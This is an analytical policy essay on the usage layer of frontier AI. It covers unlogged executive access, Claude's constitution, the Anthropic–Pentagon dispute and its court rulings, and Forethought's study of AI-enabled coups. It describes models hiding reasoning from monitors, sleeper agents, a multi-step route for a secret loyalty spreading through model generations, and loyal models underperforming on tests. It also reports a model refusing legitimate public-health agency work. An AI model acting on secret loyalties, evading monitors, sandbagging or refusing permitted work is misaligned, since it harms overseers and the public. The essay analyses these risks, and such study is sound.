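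| No log of the conversation | Whoever runs the logging system | An exemption, or an unexplained gap |

At a company where one senior engineer has all these permissions, the chief executive needs only that engineer's agreement, and no one else has to know. The records would show that a session took place and roughly how much computing it used, but not what the chief executive asked the model.

The engineer would have no strong reason to refuse. The chief executive might be planning a confidential merger, or investigating a leak by someone whose team reads the logs. An engineer who demanded the reason would be asking for the information the chief executive wanted to protect, and would risk their job over a request that was probably harmless.

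The company could require a second approval, say from the head of security. That would stop an impulsive request and ensure that one more person knew about it. But the head of security usually reports to the chief executive, who can overrule or replace an official who refuses. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could also stop the job, but OpenAI employees run it.

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so its approval would count for more, but it would have to hear about the session first. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since a policy change in April 2026, the trust receives regular briefings, can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. With these powers, the trust might uncover a poor system of internal controls, but it seems unlikely to learn of one two-hour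 session unless someone who knew about it told the trust.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that AI companies adopt an internal usage policy, with controls to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. The recommendation applies once models could replace a company's entire research staff or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. The timing makes sense, because leaders who no longer need researchers don't have to worry about them refusing. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

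At that stage, Anthropic plans to monitor itself with a system it calls "eyes on everything". It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, including by employees, but the company would still decide who reads the alerts. A chief executive who secretly retrained a model should appear in the logs, but one who only talked to a model might not, depending on what the company counts as development work.

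### Models that outsiders cannot use

How much a chief executive could do in such a session depends partly on how far the internal model is ahead of the public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources. They say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. They also say that researchers have had great trouble containing these models in internal tests, and that some of the models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

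Mills relies on anonymous sources and does not measure the gap, but there are some public signs of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

Both companies say they are holding back for safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic also cited safety when it withheld Mythos in April, after the model found thousands of unpatched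 flaws in common software, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026).

Withholding a dangerous model is often the responsible decision, but it leaves the model with the people whom the usage layer restrains least. Some people in the debate want to make this arrangement permanent. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built with them. Customers would get a drug design or a piece of software but never the model, and outsiders would have little way to estimate what else the model could do.

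Many of the employees' doubts are about their own leaders. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. That fear is mainly about releasing a model too early. An executive who misused a model internally would not have to overcome objections to its release.

### Rules that tell a model to refuse its maker

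The model itself might also refuse a request in the chief executive's session. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Some of these rules also apply to requests from the developer.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," a passage quoted in the *California Law Review* article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from deployers and users.

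Leaders who wanted to abuse their power have generally needed many people, such as soldiers, to carry out their orders, and some of those people might refuse. If AI models do the work instead, training them to refuse could replace some of that resistance. A trained refusal would work during the session, even with no log and no colleague present. It would also be harder to remove than a classifier, because somebody would have to retrain the model or find another version. Because Anthropic publishes the constitution, an employee ordered to train against it would know that the order contradicted what the company had said publicly.

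The chief executive in the example has already avoided this obstacle by asking for a model without refusals. *Claude's Constitution* might not have covered that model anyway, because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline models on general release and says in it that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

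Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would have to recognise when it applies. A chief executive could describe a plan to discredit a regulator as ordinary market research, or divide it into tasks that each look harmless. Outside users fool models in the same ways, and a chief executive would know more about which descriptions work.

The rule also has to fit with Anthropic's wish that Claude give the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it. The company says this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. A model can decline a task, but it should not try to stop the company from correcting its values. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model might come out of training with harmful values and be sure that they were right. But the company could use the same ability to train a good model out of its refusals, and its leaders could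 go further and give the model a secret loyalty to themselves.

Anthropic can also revise the constitution, and expects to. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend, which seems right for a first attempt at such difficult questions, but it means the constitution cannot yet restrain Anthropic as a national constitution restrains a government. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for shaping the model that carries no legal liability. An essay in Lawfare argues that calling Claude "a good person" draws attention away from the corporation that builds, configures and sells it, and that holds the actual power.

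If Anthropic's leaders rewrote the public constitution, outsiders could read the new version and object. If they left the text alone and trained the model differently, Anthropic might discover this from its planned logs, which it intends to search for training that conflicts with the constitution. But the alert would go only to people who work for those leaders, unless an outside auditor could see it too.

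## When a government directs the provider

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to lift two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The government made both demands of Anthropic because the developer of a closed model decides who may use it and for what. If Claude had been an open-weight model, the military could have retrained its own copy, and no company could have taken the model back from foreigners who had already downloaded it.

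As a customer, a government can bargain over a provider's terms or take its business elsewhere, while as a regulator it can command the provider and punish disobedience. The Pentagon began as Anthropic's customer, but within months it was threatening the company with powers that no ordinary customer has.

### A dispute over two uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser terms than the public ones. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets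 without a human decision.

The Pentagon did not at first treat these restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the provider's usage policy forbids it. An agency's own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret what the law allows, and if the operation is secret, a court may never review their interpretation.

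Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might be legally allowed to read certain records about a million people. At ten minutes per person, the job would take about 83 employees a full year, so the agency would probably never attempt it. If a model could do the same work in a few days, the agency could lawfully do what used to be impractical.

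The demand does not prove that the Pentagon planned either use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a private company having a veto. On 9 January 2026, he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

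Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that he had no legal basis for that order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also said that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

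The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had written the memo that justified it. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that the court cites.

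### What Anthropic can see on military systems

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A provider could do that to a customer of its public service. But Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot do that to a model installed on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude on military systems |
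|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |
| Real-time safeguards | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Review of use | Anthropic can review stored exchanges under its retention rules | Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
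| Changes to the model | Anthropic can replace or withdraw it | Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new one |

Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then has no access to it. Most of the usage layer described in earlier sections is therefore missing or outside Anthropic's control. If an analyst used Claude to search Americans' private records, Anthropic would receive no classifier alert and have no account to close. The two restrictions were promises by the customer, and Anthropic could learn of a broken promise only from a contractor, a leak or the news.

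Even asking how a government uses a model can create distrust. In a court declaration, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation during a conversation with a software supplier, and he treated this as a reason to distrust the company. The declaration did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. A provider that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask somebody, but a customer that already distrusts the provider may take the question as a threat.

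The government eventually backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining worry was what Anthropic might do to a model before delivery. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, who feared that Anthropic would respond to a disagreement by manipulating the software.

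The Pentagon has some protection against unwanted refusals. It and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, and the model does not change after installation. Testing cannot rule out every unwanted refusal, but this is also true of models from Anthropic's competitors.

Trained refusals are in the model's weights, so they are the only safeguard that still works on a network Anthropic cannot reach. They became the central issue in one of the two court cases.

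### Two laws and opposite rulings

After the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war.

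The two courts' final rulings came a month apart and also reached opposite results. The table's description of the appeals court's reasoning is based on the National Law Review's account.

| Question | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
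| What might they do? | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
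| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement is over the wording of the laws. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as aimed at hidden attacks, such as a supplier inserting malicious code. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow and had offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

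The law before the D.C. Circuit doesn't mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and one colleague, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier's reasons don't matter. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, so both rulings could be right on this point.

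The courts emphasised different facts, however. Lin described the two military restrictions as purely contractual, while Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. This matters to the Pentagon because an officer can break a contract in an emergency but may be unable to override a model's refusal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

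One recorded case gives some support to that fear. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a safeguard can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work, and that a customer and a provider can fix the fault without a blacklist.

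Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, argued that because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, it should cover only similar acts, done to subvert or deceive. If it covers any change to how a product works, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing. She warned that the government could then label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

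Her reading seems better suited to AI models, because training is how a developer makes a model do anything. Every company that trains its model to refuse some requests "manipulates" it in the majority's sense. The National Law Review points out that ordinary software might qualify too, since a supplier can usually push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The majority would answer that the Secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure will do. But it reviewed those findings lightly, accepting that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over checking the Pentagon's uses of Claude system by system.

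The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because the two courts drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin noted that Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and that Michael's memo complained of the company's hostility in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept the clause. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits.

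The refusal started the dispute, and it could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It is a weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Lin was reviewing both that wider order and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a designation, which may partly explain why they reached different conclusions.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.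 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, unless the full court reverses it. The National Law Review asks whether that covers a contractor's use of payroll software that runs on Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Anthropic may therefore lose business that the law does not forbid.

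### Who should set the limits

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse money for a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers can remove Anthropic's chief executive. A general who plans around a model needs to know that it will work, and a company can revise its usage policy more easily than Congress can revise a statute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful uses.

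Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025 illustrates this worry. He said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. If a commander had to make that call during an attack, the company would have a say in the operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports Amodei's differing position that the military makes operational decisions and that the exceptions concern broad areas of use. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a fixed ban leaves operational decisions within its limits to the military, while granting exceptions by telephone involves the company in those decisions.

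Democratic authority gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy a different model, but it does not obviously justify punishing the company that declined to sell. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and her March injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. Elected governments routinely buy from private firms on agreed terms, and a firm that refuses a contract has not overruled the government. The argument from democratic authority is stronger if only one company can supply what the military needs, because its refusal would then determine what the military could do. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from.

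The argument for letting a company refuse is that the government might misuse its power. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part, their supplier may be one of the few parties still able to refuse before harm occurs. The law is also meant to prevent such abuses, but it may lag behind the technology, and courts usually act afterward.

One company's refusal does little to constrain a government that can buy from others. If three suppliers could each do the job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all three would refuse only one time in eight. A visible penalty for the first to refuse probably makes the others less likely to refuse. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

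OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction covers every contract for AI services, so suppliers that have signed since have presumably accepted an "all lawful uses" clause. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that the press published in March, Amodei called it "safety theater". His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgement of OpenAI's terms needs independent support.

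A safety layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract, because it could block a forbidden request instead of relying on the customer's promise. How much it restrains the Pentagon depends on who can change it. If the layer blocks something legal, a customer with an "all lawful uses" clause can demand that the supplier loosen it. The layer would then restrain individual users more than the department that controls the system.

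Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but this did not change the terms their employers offered. Groups of retired officers and former judges also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

The refusal at least made the dispute public, and the lawsuits put the emails and draft terms on the record. Refusing also did not ruin Anthropic, which had told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In November the company went public at a valuation that Freedom Bunker puts at almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

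Michael has not softened his position. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses in the court record.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved software defenders. Three days later, the government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both. This time the government was acting as a regulator, and it wanted to restrict access rather than expand it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

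The information a provider normally holds about its customers doesn't reveal their citizenship. A payment card shows where a bank issued it, and a network address suggests where a computer is, but a customer may live outside their country of citizenship, like a French engineer in Chicago. Customers can also easily disguise their location, as the resellers serving China had already shown.

The problem is worse when users reach the model through a deployer. The homework app's scrambled identifiers don't show a pupil's nationality. To obey the order, the app's maker would have had to collect passports from children and pass the results to Anthropic. A multinational company might use one API account for staff from 30 countries. No setting in the usage layer could separate these people by nationality in June, because nobody had collected the necessary information.

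Checking documents would have taken time and produced errors. Suppose a service has a million users, 300,000 of them foreign nationals, and its check correctly identifies 99% of the foreign nationals. The service would still admit 3,000 people whom the order excludes. Switching the model off is the only response that certainly excludes all of them, and it takes far less time. The provider can do it alone, and customers cannot prevent it.

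This helps explain why the June order took effect so much faster than the Pentagon's demand. A provider can cut access by simply stopping service, whereas loosening a model's restrictions may require it to retrain the model and sign a new contract, and Anthropic had refused for months. Cutting access is the most powerful control in the usage layer but also the least selective, so a government that uses it in a hurry may shut out many people it did not mean to exclude.

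Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The gap was a nuisance for subscribers who used it to tidy up emails. Companies that had built products on it had a more serious problem, as did the security teams that had just received Mythos 5. Some of those teams were outside the United States, defending software that Americans probably also depend on.

Foreign customers could see from this that their access depended on a government they do not elect as well as on the provider. Complying with Anthropic's terms had not protected them. When OpenAI planned to drop Cursor, a contract required notice, but a contract cannot oblige a provider to disobey its own government. Moving to another American company would not remove the risk, because the government could send that company the same order.

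A foreign business can reduce the risk by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines, as Hugging Face advises defenders to do for a different reason. It would have to buy the hardware and accept a somewhat weaker model. The Pentagon has a better arrangement, because its installed copy of Claude keeps working whether or not Anthropic approves.

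## Does control of the usage layer concentrate power?

Unlike the Pentagon, which has its own copy of Claude, almost every customer depends on a provider that can cut it off. This dependence is the starting point for an argument that the usage layer concentrates power in whoever controls it. The argument has four premises:

1. People can reach the strongest models only through a few providers.
2. Whoever controls a provider can use its models without the limits that apply to everyone else.
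3. The provider can see how others use the models, while others cannot see how the provider uses them.
4. The models are capable enough to shift economic or political power.

If all four are true, a few executives have a tool that can change who holds power, and they can use it more freely and with less scrutiny than anyone else. A government that directs the provider may also be in this position.

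### Present evidence and forecasts

Anyone who wants the best models has to go through a few companies, and sometimes can't get them at all, as with Mythos 5. But Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests that outsiders usually get a given ability later rather than never.

There is also good evidence that a provider's filters do not constrain its leaders, because they can turn the filters off without the consent of anyone outside the company.

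There is strong evidence that providers can see what their ordinary customers do. A provider could also use records like those that led Anthropic to individual DeepSeek researchers to learn what a competitor is building or what a politician's staff are worried about. Outsiders have no similar records on the provider. The customers that are hardest for a provider to monitor are mainly those with zero data retention and the Pentagon, which has more physical force than any other customer.

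The claim that the models can shift power is fairly strong when it concerns economic dependence, but the political version rests on what future models will be able to do. The Fable 5 suspension and the Cursor dispute showed how much a business can depend on one provider. Hacking may be an early example of a more dangerous advantage, because Mythos found software flaws that Anthropic could have exploited before anyone else knew about them. But nobody has publicly documented a provider's leaders using an internal model to gain political power.

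### How AI could help someone seize a country

The most detailed version of the political argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The researchers are most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

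They did not think the AI of April 2025 could do this. They wrote that AI would need "capabilities far beyond those we see today" to raise the risk noticeably. They meant systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Models have since become much better at hacking, but that is only one of the many capabilities they listed.

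Coups today depend on people's cooperation. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They might seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. A very small force can be enough. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten.

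But the new rulers still need soldiers, officials and workers to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through society. The three researchers think advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation.

One way is to replace people with AI systems that obey a single leader. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. The robots then sometimes carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would probably have refused. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution clearly intends the military to be loyal to the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

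Another danger is a secret loyalty. The researchers describe how one could spread:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders.
2. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one it helps to build.
4. The army buys military systems that descend from these models, and the systems pass its security tests.
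5. The executive orders them to seize power.

There is some experimental evidence that a model could hide a secret loyalty. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them. But Forethought considered the deception in models of that time basic and easy to discover. Adding a secret loyalty to a leading model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Forethought expects this protection to weaken once AI systems do this work. An auditor might then have to find a loyalty that a more capable model had hidden, possibly without seeing the training data.

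Davidson suggests that it might be enough for 10% of systems to be loyal if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use abilities that nobody else has. The researchers expect access to narrow between companies because training is becoming more expensive, the first company to automate its own research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects. They also expect access to narrow within companies. Many employees can use unguarded models today, but a company might restrict more dangerous models to a few people, and its chief executive might demand unmonitored access, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability.

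A modest lead in time could then become a very large lead in ability. If the leading company's AI sped up its research tenfold and everyone else was four months behind, the company would be ahead by what the industry now achieves in 40 months. It could also put far more labour into a plan than any government. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing as efficiently as a human brain.

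### How much of this depends on the usage layer

Of these dangers, exclusive access is most directly connected to the usage layer, because the provider decides who may use a model and with which filters. Whether robots obey one leader depends on how the developer trains them and what the army agrees to buy. A secret loyalty is in the weights, so it would remain in a copy that the provider could no longer reach.

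Exclusive access may also be the least able to produce a coup on its own. When Filan asked whether a head of state could succeed with that alone, Davidson replied that this was "a lot less clear". He thought the leader would more likely ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army. Without that step, the leader would need something more like science fiction, such as hidden factories that quickly produce advanced weapons.

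Davidson calls coups by companies "more of a speculative idea" than coups by heads of state because they have so little precedent. His nearest example is the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. Filan asked why arms manufacturers have not seized power. Davidson wasn't aware of any that had tried, and he pointed out that soldiers operate the weapons and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Neither obstacle would remain if robots replaced soldiers and a single company's AI designed all of them. This answers Filan's comparison, but it depends on two large changes in how countries arm themselves, and governments would have some chance to notice and prevent both.

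The description of another interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives an estimated 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. That would be about 0.35% a year if the risk were spread evenly, but his argument implies that most of it would come after AI had become much more capable. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a number, so it is better read as a measure of how seriously to take the danger than as a prediction.

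### Coup risk against proliferation risk

Giving more people access could reduce any danger from exclusive access, but it could also give terrorists and hostile states the same abilities, which is known as proliferation. Forethought compares the two risks as access widens.

A company could try to block everyone, including its own staff, from using a dangerous ability. This works only if the guardrails are impossible to get around, because a single person who got around them would have exclusive access, possibly without anyone knowing. The researchers strongly recommend against deliberately giving access to a single actor. When several independent organisations have the ability, they can watch and resist one another. Publishing the ability prevents exclusive access, but also gives it to everyone who wants to do harm.

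Spreading an ability among more holders raises the risk of an attack but lowers the risk of a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 1% chance of using the ability for an attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 5% with five holders, and with 1,000 an attack is almost certain. A sole holder attempting a coup would face no rival with the same ability, while one of five holders would have to defeat the other four or win them over.

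The best compromise depends on the ability, and the researchers recommend different ones:

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use | It is dangerous in itself, and a single overseer could misuse it |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, and others later | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
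| AI research | Employees and auditors | Nobody should be able to create a secret loyalty that others cannot detect |
| Strategy | The public, in most cases | It is mostly useful, and sharing it prevents one side from gaining an overwhelming advantage |

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to software defenders looks much like the recommendation on hacking, and shows that the usage layer can spread power as well as concentrate it. A provider can limit a model to selected organisations only because it has not published the weights. But Anthropic and the government choose those organisations, so the people whose power the sharing is meant to limit also decide who gets access.

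Davidson told Filan that he considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he had not studied the comparison in depth. He argued that many people want power and that some of them will control advanced AI by default. He said very few people want to kill everyone, and the rest of the world has a shared interest in building defences against them. His argument is more convincing about extinction than about mass murder on a smaller scale, which needs only one capable group and a gap in the defences.

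### Rivals who could resist

Filan raised the objection that if one group used powerful AI to seize power, others could use theirs to stop it. In 2026, several companies have models good enough to make this a serious objection. Copiers have reportedly switched between these companies' models, which suggests that more than one is worth copying. Ordinary customers can also leave a provider that treats them badly, though switching takes some money or effort.

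Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar AI, but it expected the number of leading projects to fall. It wrote that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. About 15 months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That counts against Forethought's forecast, but the forecast had no deadline and could still come true if one company automates its research first.

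Competition restrains a company less when its strongest model is a secret, because rivals cannot respond to an ability they don't know about. Leaders whose model is secretly loyal to them could even tell it to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would underestimate it.

Competition law might stop a company from becoming dominant, but the researchers note that antitrust cases often take years and that American law permits a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. A company whose AI was improving ten times faster than before might have changed the market completely by the time a court ruled.

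Rivalry between American companies also does little to limit the government that can give orders to all of them.

### Open weights as a counterweight

Published weights weaken the first and third premises, because people who run a downloaded model don't depend on its developer or send the developer their requests. Each new open model also limits how long everyone else has to wait for an ability the leading companies already have.

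People who rely on open weights are probably further behind the providers' own staff than the four months Epoch AI estimates. Outsiders can test only the models they can access, so the estimate presumably leaves out the time a company spends using a model internally before releasing it. If that period lasts three months, the company's staff are about seven months ahead of open-weight users.

Forethought warns that an actor that shares a model can still keep an advantage if it controls most of the computing power needed to get the best results. For example, a small firm might run a few copies of an open model while a large provider runs millions of copies of a better one. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't rule out a secret loyalty, because researchers who inspect them may not be able to find one that the developer took care to hide.

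The US government had considered whether to restrict open weights before the 2026 dispute. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restrictions for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Kimi K3 reopened the question. On 24 July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories; by 3 August there were more than 270. He saw the letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on safety grounds, and thought the concern was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

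Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that if advanced AI is available only through a few closed models, society has a few single points of failure and depends on a few companies for a critical technology. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, a customer can keep its data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience during the July attack supports this.

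This is a good case against depending on a few suppliers. It is much weaker against a company whose leaders misuse a model they have never released, because the letter does not commit any signatory to publishing its best model. OpenAI and Google both signed but still depend on selling closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

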